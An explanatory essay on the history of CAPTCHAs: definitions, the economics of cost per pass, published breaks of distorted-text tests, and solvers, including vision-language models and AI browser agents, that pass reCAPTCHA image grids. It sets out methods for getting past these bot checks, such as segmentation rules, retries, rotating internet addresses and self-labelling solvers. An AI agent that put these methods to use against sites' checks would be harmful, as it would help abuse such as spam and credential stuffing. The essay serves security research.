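# What the history of CAPTCHAs shows about tests that humans pass and AI fails

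## What a CAPTCHA tests and how to measure its margin

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to let people in and keep programs out. Common versions ask visitors to retype a warped word or click every bus in a grid of street photographs. The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". It is automated in that a computer acts as the judge, whereas in Alan Turing's original game a human judge questions two hidden players and has to work out which one is the machine.

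Sites want such a test because automation turns harmless acts into harmful ones. For example, a script that opens thousands of free email accounts a minute supplies a spammer with addresses. The founding paper, *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003), describes an online poll from November 1999 that asked for the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program to vote for their own school, and students at MIT responded with another. MIT finished with 21,156 votes and Carnegie Mellon with 21,032, while every other school had fewer than 1,000. Course notes from Rutgers University also list ticket scalping, web scraping and password guessing as abuses. Login pages are still a target. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) puts credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, first among the attacks that CAPTCHAs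 are meant to block.

The designers needed a task that a computer could set and mark by the million but could not do. Distorted text fits because the program picks a word, draws it and bends it, so it has the answer without reading the picture. In 1997 Andrei Broder's team at AltaVista, an early search engine, used distorted text against spammers who were submitting web addresses automatically. People complete broken shapes and pick letters out of clutter with little effort, and the text-reading software of the time did neither well. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) also lists practical advantages: people practise reading from childhood, every character has its own key, eight keystrokes allow more than a trillion answers, and an ordinary desktop processor could produce over 300 such tests a second.

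### The 2003 definition

Moni Naor's *Verification of a human in the loop* had already proposed tests that are easy for people but that the best known programs fail a non-negligible fraction of the time. The 2003 paper made this exact. It defined the success of any person or program A over a test V as the probability that V accepts A's answers, taken over the random choices of both A and V.

A test V is (α, β)-human executable if at least a share α of the population has a probability greater than β of passing it. With α = 0.95 and β = 0.9, at least 95% of people must have more than a 90% chance of passing. Only trials on people can establish this, and the result depends on who takes part, since a colour-blind person may fail a test that others find trivial.

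The condition on machines, which borrows a method from cryptography, is that a program that passes the test must be an advance in AI. An AI problem is a set of instances, a probability distribution for drawing them and a function that gives the right answers. It is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program correctly answers a share δ of the instances within time τ, and if AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. V is then an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if it is (α, β)-human executable and if some procedure converts any program with success above η over V into a (δ, τ) solution of a hard AI problem.

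If a test shows a distorted picture and asks for its label, a program that passes has directly solved the labelling problem. The conversion takes more steps for a design called MATCHA, which shows two images and asks whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. To find the original of a distorted picture, a program that passes MATCHA can be run on that picture paired with every image in the library, and one of the images it accepts is then chosen at random. Von Ahn and colleagues prove that if the program answers MATCHA correctly with probability η and the library has N images, this method finds the original with probability at least η / (1 + 2N(1 − η)). For N = 1,000 and η = 0.99, that is about 4.7%, against 0.1% for a blind guess when all the images are equally likely. So even for a program that is nearly perfect at the test, the proof can guarantee only a mediocre solver of the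 underlying problem.

Here, "hard" means hard at the time of writing. Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass, because on a mechanistic view the human brain is a program that does. The paper acknowledges that many AI researchers expect every hard AI problem to be solved eventually, but notes that breaking a CAPTCHA would at least mean progress on a useful one. It adds that a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the short time between question and answer. A solver written next year cannot compromise this year's sign-ups, whereas someone who breaks a code next year can read mail encrypted with it this year.

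The paper also describes repetition as a defence. By setting enough puzzles in a row, a designer can bring any positive difference between human and machine success rates as close to 1 as they like. Suppose people pass a puzzle 90% of the time and a program passes 40% of the time. If the site sets ten puzzles and requires at least seven right answers, people get through 98.7% of the time and the program 5.5%. But people then have to do ten puzzles. The number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the difference, so if the difference falls from 50 percentage points to 5, visitors have to do about a hundred times as many.

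### Free examples and free marking

The features that make a CAPTCHA easy to run also help attackers break it. The "public" in the name is a security requirement that the test should hold even against an attacker who has its code, with only the random numbers behind each puzzle kept secret. But an attacker with the code can generate as many puzzles as they want, each with its answer, and use them to train a machine-learning system.

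Many sites keep their generators private, so an attacker has to imitate them. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, wrote imitation generators for several text CAPTCHAs and trained neural networks on what they described as "infinite" labelled data. Their networks for Wikipedia and Facebook read over 90% of the imitations but almost none of the real puzzles, because of differences too small for a person to notice. Making the imitation distortions more varied removed much of the protection that secrecy had given, raising recognition of real puzzles to 81% for Wikipedia and 42% for Facebook.

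The site also shows the attacker whether each answer was right, because it has to admit or refuse each visitor. A pass confirms the whole answer, but a failure shows only that something in it was wrong. A program that passes 1% of the time gets about one confirmed example per hundred attempts, while a good program gets one from nearly every attempt. This feedback is therefore most useful to attackers whose programs already work well.

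A learning attacker is a program whose solver improves from examples, from feedback, or from retraining after the defence changes. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) describes one that combines a fast image detector with a slower vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text). The vision-language model handles the images the detector is unsure of, and its answers become training data for the detector. When the researchers altered the images to make the detector fail, the vision-language model could still read most of them, and retraining on its answers restored much of the detector's accuracy without any human labelling. The fact that programs fail a test today is therefore little assurance that a learning attacker will still fail it next month.

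### The gap and the price of a pass

We can compare tests using two measures. The perceptual gap is the human pass rate minus the machine pass rate on the same test, in percentage points. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) is a set of interactive puzzles built to stop AI models that operate a browser. People passed 98.8% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on its most expensive setting, passed 5.9% of the time, a gap of 92.9 points.

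That gap may have been safe. But Chellapilla and colleagues had warned in 2005 that a test that people pass 90% of the time and machines 1%, an almost identical gap of 89 points, might well fail to keep scripts out. The difference is that the GPT-5.2 run cost about $3,122, whereas a script in 2005 could fail all day for almost nothing.

The second measure is therefore cost per pass. If each attempt costs *a* and succeeds with probability *p*, a pass takes 1/*p* attempts on average and costs *a*/*p*. The attack is profitable when the value of a pass, *v*, is greater than *a*/*p*. For example, if an attempt costs $0.001 and the pass rate is 1%, a pass takes 100 attempts on average and costs $0.10. An attacker who can make $0.11 from an account therefore has reason to continue, even though the program fails 99 times in 100. *Broken Gates* (2026) attributes the security of a CAPTCHA entirely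 to this asymmetry of cost.

Chellapilla and colleagues therefore wanted people to pass about 90% of the time and scripts no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with the limit for scripts depending on the cost of the attack and the value of the service. At $0.001 an attempt, their target makes a pass cost $10. They estimated that a test at email sign-up added at most about 0.002 cents to the cost of a spam message. That was less than even the low estimate of what a message cost or earned, 0.0025 cents, and many spammers charged or earned five to ten times as much. Under a looser convention, cited by Le and colleagues, a CAPTCHA is broken if machines pass it 1% of the time. The two thresholds differ a hundredfold because each depends on an unstated guess about *a* and *v*, and neither guess holds for every site.

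The simple ratio leaves out the cost of building the solver. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) describes a hypothetical business that spends $10,000 on a program with 30% accuracy when it could hire people at $0.50 per thousand solutions. The program would need about 20 million successes, from over 65 million attempts, to break even, and an alert site would have changed its puzzle long before then. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ready-made AI models need no training for the particular puzzle, which weakens this protection.

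Rate limits change the sum in a less obvious way. Motoyama and colleagues found that many forums blocked an internet address after five to seven failures. Such a cap looks decisive, but if the attacker can come back under a new address for free, the average cost of a pass is still *a*/*p*. The cap bites only when a fresh start costs something. If each new address costs *s* and allows *k* attempts, then

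cost per pass = *a*/*p* + *s* / (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

where the last denominator is the chance of at least one pass in *k* independent attempts. The figures below are illustrative, with attempts at $0.001, five attempts per address and new addresses at $0.01 each.

| Pass rate per attempt | Cost per pass, no cap | Chance of a pass in five attempts | Cost per pass with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $10.00 | 0.05% | $30.00 |
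| 1% | $0.10 | 4.9% | $0.30 |
| 43.5% | $0.0023 | 94% | $0.013 |
| 90% | $0.0011 | over 99.9% | $0.011 |

For an account worth 20 cents, the cap makes the 1% solver unprofitable but does not stop the 43.5% solver. Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured that higher rate on one type of Google's image puzzles, using a free model on a laptop. Once a program passes about half the time, a limit on failures hardly matters, and the site has to limit successes as well. Some sites do. Andreas Plesner, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, told Live Science for *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?* that his team changed its internet address for every test, because an address with many solved puzzles got harder ones or lost access. An attacker facing such a limit pays mostly for addresses and little for solving the puzzles.

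### Equilibrium or closure

Informed people have disagreed for twenty years about whether defenders can maintain a gap between people and machines or whether it will close. Chellapilla and colleagues expected the "sweet spot" of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for computers to shrink, because computers get faster and vision research advances, while people are unlikely to get better at reading warped letters. Five years later, Motoyama and colleagues thought a conscientious defender had "largely won" against software. They argued that in most security contests the attacker produces novelties and the defender has to recognise them, but CAPTCHAs reverse these roles, because the site can introduce a new puzzle quickly and the attacker then has to solve a hard recognition problem and pay a programmer to do it.

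The second argument depends on attackers needing more effort to relearn a redesigned CAPTCHA than the site needs to redesign it. This was true in 2010, but it may no longer hold for an attacker like the one Salman and Bicakci built, which labels its own training data. An equilibrium requires a supply of new tasks that are easy for people but not for machines, and designers must be able to find these tasks with no more effort than attackers need to learn them.

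## Distorted text, 2000 to 2014

Distorted-text CAPTCHAs provide the longest record of designers looking for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The website idrive.com put a CAPTCHA on its sign-up page in 2000, PayPal used one against fraud in 2001, and Yahoo protected its free email accounts with EZ-Gimpy, a test from Carnegie Mellon. Over the next decade or so, designers repeatedly changed what made the text hard to read, and researchers attacked each new difficulty.

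### Whole words in clutter

EZ-Gimpy showed a single English word, bent and laid over a busy background. A harder version, Gimpy, showed ten words overlapping in pairs, and the visitor had to type any three of them. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) described programs that passed EZ-Gimpy 92% of the time (176 of 191 puzzles) and Gimpy 33% of the time. The Gimpy figure is rough because it comes from only 24 puzzles, but even half that rate would have been enough for a spammer. Mori and Malik gave no human pass rate and wrote only that most people succeed.

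Their method described each point on an outline by roughly how much of the rest of the outline lay near or far, and in which direction. Because this description was coarse, bending a word changed it little. The programs quickly compared a sample of points from the puzzle with a stored library, discarded most candidates, and then compared the remaining few more slowly and carefully.

Small vocabularies helped programs solve both tests. EZ-Gimpy used 561 words, so a program that had found possible letters in the image could discard any sequence that did not spell one of those words. In Gimpy, overlapping words made many letters illegible in isolation, even to a person. But the first or last two letters of a word were often clear, and they ruled out most of the 411 words on Gimpy's list.

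*Up to the Challenge*, a SIAM News article of November 2002, reported the break before the paper came out. In it, Manuel Blum, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, was delighted, particularly because the technique was general. Yahoo's Udi Manber was pleased as an academic, but "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done". In *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, Moy and colleagues (2004) then raised the pass rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% and passed a four-letter variant, Gimpy-r, 78% of the time. Yahoo introduced its second-generation test in August 2004.

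### Finding letters and naming them

To read distorted text, a program must find where each character begins and ends (segmentation) and identify each character (recognition). In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard (2004) found that most tests then on the market were pure recognition tasks, and that machine learning broke them easily.

In a follow-up study, *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested people on the same task. They showed isolated characters to 44 employees of a large software company and to a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise images from labelled examples. In each of seven experiments, they increased one kind of distortion far beyond what a real site would use. The network did as well as people or better in all seven.

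The differences were largest when the distortion was heavy. When the researchers added fine ripples along the strokes, people read very well up to level 40 on the study's scale and poorly from level 60, while the network's accuracy stayed above 99.5% at level 60 and above 96% at level 80. Human accuracy also fell quickly once thin lines across the letters passed a moderate density, while the network's stayed above 95%. Thick lines over the letters eventually made the network fail, but they lowered human accuracy more.

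The network was trained on 90,000 characters in each experiment, far more practice than any website visitor gets. But an attacker can train a program the same way, so this comparison is the one that matters for security. So if a site distorted its letters more, people would start failing the test before programs did.

That left segmentation, and a little arithmetic shows how much now depended on it. If a program cuts a puzzle correctly with probability *s* and recognises each of its *n* characters with probability *r*, its pass rate is

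*s* × *r*ⁿ

With *r* at 0.95, a program that always cuts the puzzle correctly passes an eight-character puzzle 66% of the time. A site that relied only on adding characters would need a puzzle of about 180 characters to meet the Microsoft team's limit of one pass in 10,000 attempts. A person who reads 99% of characters correctly would pass that puzzle only 16% of the time. If the site keeps to eight characters, it can meet the limit only if the program cuts no more than about one puzzle in 6,600 correctly.

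### Microsoft's false letters

Microsoft's own test, in use since 2002, relied on this. It showed eight capital letters and digits among random arcs. Some arcs were as thick as the strokes of a letter and could be mistaken for one. Thinner arcs joined neighbouring letters, and arcs in the background colour cut through letters. The segmentation programs of the time could not distinguish the letters from the arcs.

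Yan and El Ahmad (2008), in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, got past the arcs with simple rules they worked out by studying 100 puzzles. Their program turned the picture black and white, repaired one-pixel cracks, and cut the picture wherever a column had no ink. It then filled each connected patch of ink with a different colour, like the paint-bucket tool in a drawing program, to get a list of separate objects.

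The program still had to separate characters from arcs. Any object with a closed loop, such as an A or an 8, had to be a character, because the arcs had no loops. An object without a loop was probably an arc if it had 50 pixels or fewer, or if it lay above or below the line of text. Every puzzle had exactly eight characters, so if fewer than eight objects remained, some characters were stuck together. The program identified the objects that contained more than one character, mainly by their width, and cut each into equal parts.

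Yan and El Ahmad's program correctly cut 92% of 500 new puzzles into single characters, taking about 84 milliseconds per puzzle on an ordinary desktop computer. They estimated that about 61% of puzzles could be solved this way, because they had not run a recogniser on the pieces. The estimate multiplies 0.92 by 0.95⁸, using the 95% recognition rate that the Microsoft team had reported for single characters. They considered it conservative because the letters in the real puzzles were less distorted than the ones Microsoft had tested. The estimated rate is about 6,000 times what the designers had aimed for.

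Much of the attack depended on details that a designer could change, such as the fixed length, and Yan and El Ahmad did not think they had disproved the principle that a CAPTCHA should resist segmentation. They favoured pushing the characters together until they touched, as Google's test nearly did. Their program separated the characters correctly in only 12 of 100 Google puzzles, for an estimated pass rate of 8.7%, and it succeeded on those only because some gaps remained. Google appeared to have closed the gaps before the paper came out.

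### Crowded letters

Crowding also made the puzzles harder for people. An r pushed against an n looks like an m, and a c against an l looks like a d. Visitors could not resolve such ambiguities by looking more carefully. Yan and El Ahmad found them in 6% of Google's puzzles in 2007 and in about 10% of the puzzles in a crowded test that Yahoo launched in March 2008. Yahoo's test was also weak against programs, with an estimated pass rate of 25.9%, partly because the width of the text revealed the number of characters.

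Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, tried one tool on the tests of 15 popular websites and services. They thought the old target of limiting programs to one success in 10,000 attempts was too ambitious, so they counted a test as broken if the tool got 1% of answers right. By that standard, the tool broke 13 of the 15. It passed the test of the games company Blizzard 70% of the time by filtering out every colour that the letters did not use. It passed eBay's 43% of the time because eBay always showed six digits of nearly equal width, so the tool could guess where to separate them without detecting any boundary.

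The two tests that withstood the tool were Google's own and reCAPTCHA, a ready-made test that Google supplied to hundreds of thousands of other sites. Google's own test had been in use for more than four years, and the tool solved none of its puzzles. The test crowded its letters together and varied their number and size, which left the tool no basis for a guess.

Three years later Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014), in *The End is Nigh*, eliminated cutting as a separate step. Their program marked every plausible cut and scored each piece between two cuts by how closely it resembled characters it had already learned. It then chose the answer by a vote among the possible ways of dividing the word, weighted by those scores. Since a wrong cut usually produced a piece that resembled no letter, the recognition scores largely determined where to divide the word. The program needed well under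 1,000 example puzzles for each test, plus some human labelling of pieces it had misread, and took about six seconds per puzzle on a laptop.

The table compares the two solvers on the five tests for which the 2011 paper also gives human rates. Those rates come from an earlier study and are optimistic, because its researchers collected the puzzles from live websites and did not know the true answers. The 2014 column is for the versions in use around 2011.

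| Test | People | Solver of 2011 | Solver of 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorize | 95–98% | 66% | not tested |
| Blizzard | 89–95% | 70% | not tested |
| eBay | 93% | 43% | 51% |
| Baidu | 90–93% | 5% | 39% |
| reCAPTCHA | 72–75% | 0% | 23% |

Of these five tests, people most often failed the one that stopped the 2011 program. From the earlier solver to the later one, the perceptual gap fell from at least 85 points to at most 54 on Baidu's test, and from at least 72 to at most 52 on reCAPTCHA.

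Baidu and reCAPTCHA had both changed their tests by 2013, so Bursztein and colleagues tried their general program on the new versions too. Baidu's switch to hollow letters raised the program's pass rate from 39% to 55%, while reCAPTCHA's heavier distortion lowered it from 22.67% to 22.34%. An earlier attack, built by hand for the 2011 reCAPTCHA, had done better on that test, at 40.4%, but its creators acknowledged that it could not solve CNN's test, which the general program passed 51% of the time. When a test is redesigned, an attacker with a hand-built program has to start a new research project, while one with the general program needs only a few hundred labelled examples. Defenders therefore lose most of the advantage they had from being able to change the puzzle first.

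### Google breaks its own test

*Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a network built at Google to read house numbers for the company's maps. The network takes in the whole picture and gives one output for the length of the number and one for the digit at each position. It doesn't separate the digits first, and it isn't told where one stops and the next starts. A similar network trained on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA text reached 99.8% accuracy.

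They did not report how people did on the same puzzles. If people scored no higher than the 72–75% in the table, AI outscored them by about 25 points. This comparison is rough because the versions differ.

Outsiders could not have copied this result immediately. Bursztein and colleagues, who had experimented with similar networks, attributed the dramatic gains to large training sets, and Google was well placed to gather examples because it ran reCAPTCHA. But the shortage of examples was now the only obstacle. Computers could both separate characters and recognize them, so designers of text puzzles had no other part of reading to rely on.

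### Why more distortion did not help

Defenders could still have made the text harder. As early as 2005, Chellapilla and colleagues described an arms race in which the tests were getting more difficult for genuine users while attackers improved. In the 2014 paper, Bursztein and colleagues measured this effect by drawing six-letter puzzles in plain Arial and squeezing the letters together one pixel at a time, from no overlap to seven pixels. They gave 2,000 puzzles at each of the eight settings to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and ran their program on the same settings. When the letters overlapped enough to bring the program's success rate close to 0%, people passed less than 20% of the time.

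The experiment varied only the spacing, and the researchers discarded answers that took more than 15 seconds, which may have excluded some careful readers. A cleverer mixture of distortions might have done somewhat better, but reCAPTCHA attempted one with its heavier distortion in 2013 and gained a third of a percentage point.

Other ways of hardening CAPTCHAs had the same problem. In 2011, Bursztein and colleagues studied the effect of replacing digits with a mix of digits, capitals and lowercase letters. Human accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%, while the program's dropped from 100% to 92%, with the attacker needing to collect only 40 examples instead of 10.

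The gap between the human and program pass rates can never be larger than the human pass rate. Distortion widens the gap only while it lowers the program's pass rate more than the human one. Once the program's pass rate is near zero, more distortion only makes more people fail. So for any given solver the gap has a peak, and a better solver lowers the peak because stopping it takes more distortion, which more people fail to read.

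A site may have good reason to go past that peak. If it cuts a program's pass rate from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for each pass, although the gap changes by less than a percentage point. But the site's visitors also fail more often. Yan and El Ahmad had expected CAPTCHAs to develop as cryptography did, with each successful attack leading to a sturdier system. I think the comparison fails here because a harder picture is a considerable burden on honest users, who barely notice a longer encryption key.

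### The time that text bought

Even so, text CAPTCHAs were not a failure. Companies used them for over a decade, much of it after researchers had shown how to break one or another of them. Yahoo's second-generation test appeared 21 months after SIAM News reported the break of EZ-Gimpy. Microsoft's test had been running, with improvements, for about five years when Yan and El Ahmad attacked it in the summer of 2007, and the two knew of no earlier effective attack on its segmentation. Google's went unbroken for at least four years. These intervals did not get steadily shorter, as one might expect if attackers were simply getting faster.

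Real attackers also had weaker tools than the research suggests. In February 2008 a security firm examined a program that opened Microsoft email accounts in bulk. The program passed the CAPTCHA 30–35% of the time, about half the rate Yan and El Ahmad estimated for their own method. It sent each picture to a remote server, and outsiders could not tell whether software or low-paid workers solved it. Even in 2014, Bursztein and colleagues thought reproducing their solver would cost more than hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs.

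This defence dates each break by its publication, but spammers do not publish their attacks, so a test with no known attack may have been broken privately for years. Still, a site that changes its puzzle every few years does not need one that lasts for ever. A gap between humans and machines can therefore be useful even as it closes, as long as there is another puzzle to move to.

On 3 December 2014, Vinay Shet announced in *Are you a robot?* a version of reCAPTCHA in which many visitors would only have to tick a box saying that they were not a robot. Shet was the product manager for reCAPTCHA and had co-written the paper with the 99.8% result. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Upgrades Security From 'reCAPTCHA' to 'No CAPTCHA reCAPTCHA'*, visitors whom the new system could not classify as human or bot still got the old distorted words, and on phones Google began to offer grids of pictures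 instead. Google shut down the original text version on 31 March 2018.

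## Image grids and a solver that retrains

If ticking the box is not enough for Google's system, reCAPTCHA v2 shows the visitor an image grid with an instruction such as "select all images with buses". In one format, the grid consists of nine separate photographs, and some versions replace each photograph the visitor clicks with a new one until no buses are left. In the other, the grid is a single photograph divided into 16 squares, and the visitor must select every square that contains part of the bus. Both formats require recognising objects, but the second also requires finding their edges.

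Google's image puzzles used few kinds of object, although photographs vary far more than printed letters. Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, collected 10,385 puzzles from eight websites in 2019 and found only 19 kinds. Buses, traffic lights, crosswalks, cars and fire hydrants made up over three-quarters of the total. Sivakorn and Gottlieb found 13 kinds in the 1,000 puzzles they collected for their 2026 study. An attacker could therefore prepare for nearly every kind of object Google would show, as Mori and Malik had done with the 561 words of EZ-Gimpy.

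### Solvers from 2016 to 2026

Sivakorn had first attacked reCAPTCHA v2 ten years earlier, with Iasonas Polakis and Angelos Keromytis. Their 2016 program used neural networks that label pictures with words, and it passed 70.78% of the puzzles in about 19 seconds each. According to Hossen and colleagues, Google at the time accepted one or two wrong selections as long as enough of the others were right.

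Google later replaced simple pictures of single objects with busy street scenes, which worked well against this kind of solver. Hossen and colleagues tried four commercial picture-labelling services on 100 live puzzles each, and the services passed between 19% and 47%. A classifier the team trained on over 98,000 images passed 21%. A square with a crosswalk might also contain a car and a traffic light, and the labels often covered everything except the crosswalk. When a bus stretched across several squares, the programs missed the squares containing only a small piece of it.

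The busier pictures had widened the gap between humans and programs until the team switched from labelling images to using an object detector, which finds objects in a whole photograph and draws a box round each. Their solver selected every square that touched a box round the requested kind of object. On four live websites it passed 656 of 788 tests, or 83.25%, in about 20 seconds each. Most passes took one grid, and a few took up to five. Site owners can choose among three levels of strictness, but the choice made no clear difference. In 50 puzzles at each level, the solver passed 82% at the easiest, 78% at the middle and 84% at the strictest. The team told Google about an early version in August 2019, and by March 2020 they had seen no change that stopped it.

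Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, reported a pass rate of 100%, against 68–71% for earlier work (they left the 83.25% out of this comparison). The 100% is the share of sessions passed, and in each session the program could keep trying puzzles until Google let it in. In one series of 100 sessions, the median was 13 puzzles and the maximum was 91. The median fell to 5 in a later series with simulated mouse movement, and then to 2 when the browser also carried a real user's history and cookies, so Google's system evidently uses these signals as well as the answers. An earlier series, run from a single internet address, stopped in its 21st session after about 200 puzzles. The program also skipped 16-square grids for four of the 13 kinds of object, which its model did not cover. Given one picture at a time, its classifier chose the right kind 82.4% of the time,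 so the 100% pass rate depends a good deal on retries.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb measured how often one solver got single puzzles right and how often it passed whole sessions. Their free models got 58% of nine-photograph grids and 43.5% of 16-square grids exactly right, yet the solver passed 463 of 500 sessions, or 92.6%, with up to 20 puzzles allowed in each. Live marking was also more forgiving than their own, which counted one wrong square as a failure. If the puzzles were independent and one right answer were enough, even the 43.5% rate would leave only about one session in 90,000 unsolved after 20 tries, but 37 of the 500 failed. Sivakorn and Gottlieb attribute these failures to Google's system, which kept serving puzzles to a visitor it had marked as suspicious. The failed sessions also contained many 16-square grids, but the grids did not necessarily cause the failures. They may have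 been a result of the suspicion, since Hossen and colleagues had found that suspicious visitors get harder puzzles.

All these solvers either were trained on reCAPTCHA's objects or used methods fitted to its grids. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, by Teoh, Lin and colleagues, presented a more general solver, Halligan, in August 2025. Halligan uses GPT-4o, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to turn the instruction into a goal and the puzzle into a set of possible moves, then searches for the moves that best meet the goal. With no training or worked examples, it solved 1,577 of 2,600 puzzles (60.7%) across 26 types. Salman and Bicakci report that it solved 68.0% of reCAPTCHA v2 puzzles with one attempt at each.

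That is lower than the object detector's rate five years earlier. But the detector needed about 17 days of training and could only solve puzzles about finding objects. Halligan would still pass a good share of the time if a website switched from one of the 26 puzzle types to another. In a separate 30-day test, it solved 70.6% of unfamiliar puzzles that customers had sent to human solving services. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reports that over a quarter of Halligan's failures on the 2,600 puzzles were near misses, such as a slider a few pixels out of place. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes smaller general models, trained on CAPTCHA examples, that did slightly better than Halligan on average over the 26 types and usually needed fewer steps.

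For a time, general models still failed nearly all 16-square grids. Roundtable, a company that builds human-verification systems, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 operate a browser on Google's demonstration page for *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*. The best model passed 60% of trials, but none solved more than 2% of the 16-square grids. The models nearly always selected a rectangle, whatever the shape of the object. The Roundtable researchers found this format the easiest to solve themselves.

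By September 2026 that weakness had shrunk. Sivakorn and Gottlieb gave saved puzzles to Claude Sonnet 5, which got 191 of 200 nine-photograph grids and 101 of 200 16-square grids exactly right. These results aren't directly comparable to Roundtable's, because Roundtable's agents had to work on a live page and often ran out of time. Time was still a problem for Claude Sonnet 5, which averaged 84 seconds on a 16-square grid, while a live session expires after about two minutes. In a small live trial, every failure Sivakorn and Gottlieb observed was a timeout.

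Salman and Bicakci avoided the delay by giving most of the work to a fast classifier. Their solver passed all 100 sessions on Google's demonstration page and solved 181 of the 206 puzzles in them (87.9%) on the first attempt. The median puzzle took 17 seconds.

| Solver | Where tested | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture labelling, 2016 | The simpler puzzles of the time | A puzzle, with some errors allowed | 70.78% |
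| Object detector, 2020 | Four live websites | A test, usually of one grid | 83.25% |
| Trained classifier, 2024 | Google's demonstration page | A session, with retries | 100% |
| Halligan, 2025 | A benchmark of 26 puzzle types | A reCAPTCHA v2 puzzle, one attempt | 68.0% |
| Free local models, 2026 | Demonstration and live pages | A session of up to 20 puzzles | 92.6% |
| Classifier with general model, 2026 | Google's demonstration page | A session, with retries | 100% |
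| The same solver | The same sessions | A puzzle at the first attempt | 87.9% |

These rates were measured under different protocols, so they can't be read as a single upward trend. The two most similar measurements, Halligan's 68.0% and Salman and Bicakci's 87.9%, both count first attempts, but one comes from a benchmark and the other from a live page. Even 100 passes in 100 sessions are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. But every rate in the table is far above the 1% at which researchers had called a text CAPTCHA broken, and the differences in protocol are much too small to change that.

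### How people do on the same grids

*An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) reported that people took an average of 18 seconds to solve reCAPTCHA's image puzzles, or 22 seconds when the puzzle was part of a more natural task. Its figure for bots, 17.5 seconds, matches the 17.47 seconds that Hossen and colleagues reported for grids without replacement pictures, so it appears to compare people in 2023 with a program from 2020. Across several kinds of CAPTCHA, people were 50–85% accurate and bots 85–100%. The human range is not a pass rate for image grids, and its low end comes from distorted text.

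Hossen and colleagues made a closer comparison by sending 500 reCAPTCHA puzzles to each of five services that sell solutions by human workers. The services solved between 67.2% and 98.2% of the puzzles, and 85.4% overall. The team's own program solved 83.25%, so it was about 2 percentage points worse than the average service at recognizing the images, and 15 points worse than the best. The services took between 73 and 131 seconds per puzzle, presumably including the wait for a free worker. These workers may be more skilled than ordinary visitors, or more careless, so ordinary visitors' success rates may differ.

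Plesner and colleagues compared their program with one person under the same conditions. The person needed 3.5 puzzles per session on average and the program 2.7, a difference that could be due to chance. But the person got mostly grids with replacement pictures, while the program got mostly the other kinds, so they did not really take the same test.

*Dazed & Confused* (2023), a large study of reCAPTCHA v2 in real use, found that 40% of participants considered the image version annoying or very annoying, against fewer than 10% for the checkbox alone. Participants also got faster at ticking the box with practice, with first attempts 35% slower than tenth ones, but this added speed does nothing to keep programs out.

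### Altering the pictures

More difficult photographs would have the same problem as distorted text, because people would fail too. A site can instead use adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that mislead a program but leave them easy for people to recognise. If these worked reliably, they would widen the gap between human and program success rates without making the test harder for visitors.

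Google may have been altering its CAPTCHA images to mislead solvers by 2020. Hossen and colleagues picked out 52 extremely noisy images from the 1,048 their solver had processed. Commercial labelling services often gave these images entirely wrong labels, sometimes with over 90% confidence. Random noise does not usually cause such errors. The team suspected the alterations were deliberate but could not confirm this without access to Google's code.

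The noise also hurt their detector, which found only 114 of the 203 target objects in those images. After they retrained it on pictures they had blurred and added noise to, it found 149. Further training on 500 altered pictures from reCAPTCHA raised this to 167, or 82%, although the number of wrongly labelled objects also rose from 1 to 13. A fairly small set of examples was enough to overcome the defence, but people had to prepare the labelled training data.

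Salman and Bicakci's solver gets its labels from its own general model instead. Its fast part is the classifier that Plesner and colleagues published, which takes about 4 milliseconds per photograph. If the classifier's confidence is below 70%, or if the instruction names an object the classifier wasn't trained to recognize, the photograph goes to the general model, Qwen-7B-VL. This is a vision-language model that anyone can download, and it takes about 225 milliseconds per photograph. On unaltered photographs of 16 kinds of object, the classifier alone was right 75.5% of the time and the general model 80.5%. Together they reached 85.4%, with 30% of the photographs going to the general model.

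The researchers then took the defender's side and altered photographs to fool the classifier. Suppose *x* is a photograph, *y* its correct label and *L* a measure of the classifier's error. The defender looks for a change δ that makes *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) as large as possible while moving no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search begins with a random change and repeats one step ten times:

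δ ← clip(δ + sign(∇*L*))

The gradient ∇*L* gives the direction in which changing each colour value increases the error. Each step moves every value one unit in that direction, and the clip keeps the total change within the limit of 4.

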